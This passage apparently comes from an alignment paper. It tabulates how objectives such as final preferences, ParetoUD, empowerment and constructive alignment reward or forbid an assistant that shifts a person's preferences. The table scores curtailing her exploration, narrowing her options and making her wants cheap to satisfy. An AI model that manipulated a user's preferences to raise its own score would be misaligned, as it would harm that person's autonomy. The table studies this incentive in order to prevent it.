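The entries below follow from the definitions and worked examples, not from experiments with people. They assume that the assistant models the person correctly and has a horizon long enough to include the benefits of exploring. With a short horizon, an assistant may gain by cutting exploration short under any objective that scores the person's satisfaction.

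| Remedy | Curtailing exploration | Narrowing options | Making wants predictable | Making wants cheap | Help it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final preferences | Pays if it leaves her easier to please | Pays | Pays | Pays, even at short horizons | Whatever only her earlier selves wanted |
| Preferences without the assistant | Can pay if she would not have explored alone | Pays | No direct gain | No direct gain | Improving on what she would have become |
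| No influence allowed | Forbidden if exploring would have changed her | Allowed if her preferences develop as before | Forbidden | Forbidden | Teaching, therapy, most new information |
| Privileged preferences | Pays if she might discover other wants | Pays, often more than before | No direct gain | No direct gain | Whatever the chosen preferences leave out |
| ParetoUD | Forbidden if any self loses | Forbidden if any self loses | Forbidden if any self loses | Forbidden if any self loses | Anything one possible self objects to |
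| Counterfactual learning | Can pay if she would not have explored alone | Pays | No direct gain | No direct gain | Full authority for later corrections |
| Path-specific objective | No gain from preserving her tastes | Pays | No gain, but can happen by accident | No gain, but can happen by accident | Credit for improving her tastes |
| Empowerment | Loses reward | Loses reward | No gain; the reverse may pay if her actual choices count | No gain | Protecting her from her own mistakes |
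| *Constructive Alignment* | Restricted while the assistant is unsure | Restricted while the assistant is unsure | Limited, but opposite shifts cancel out | Limited by the influence budget | Depends on limits nobody has set |
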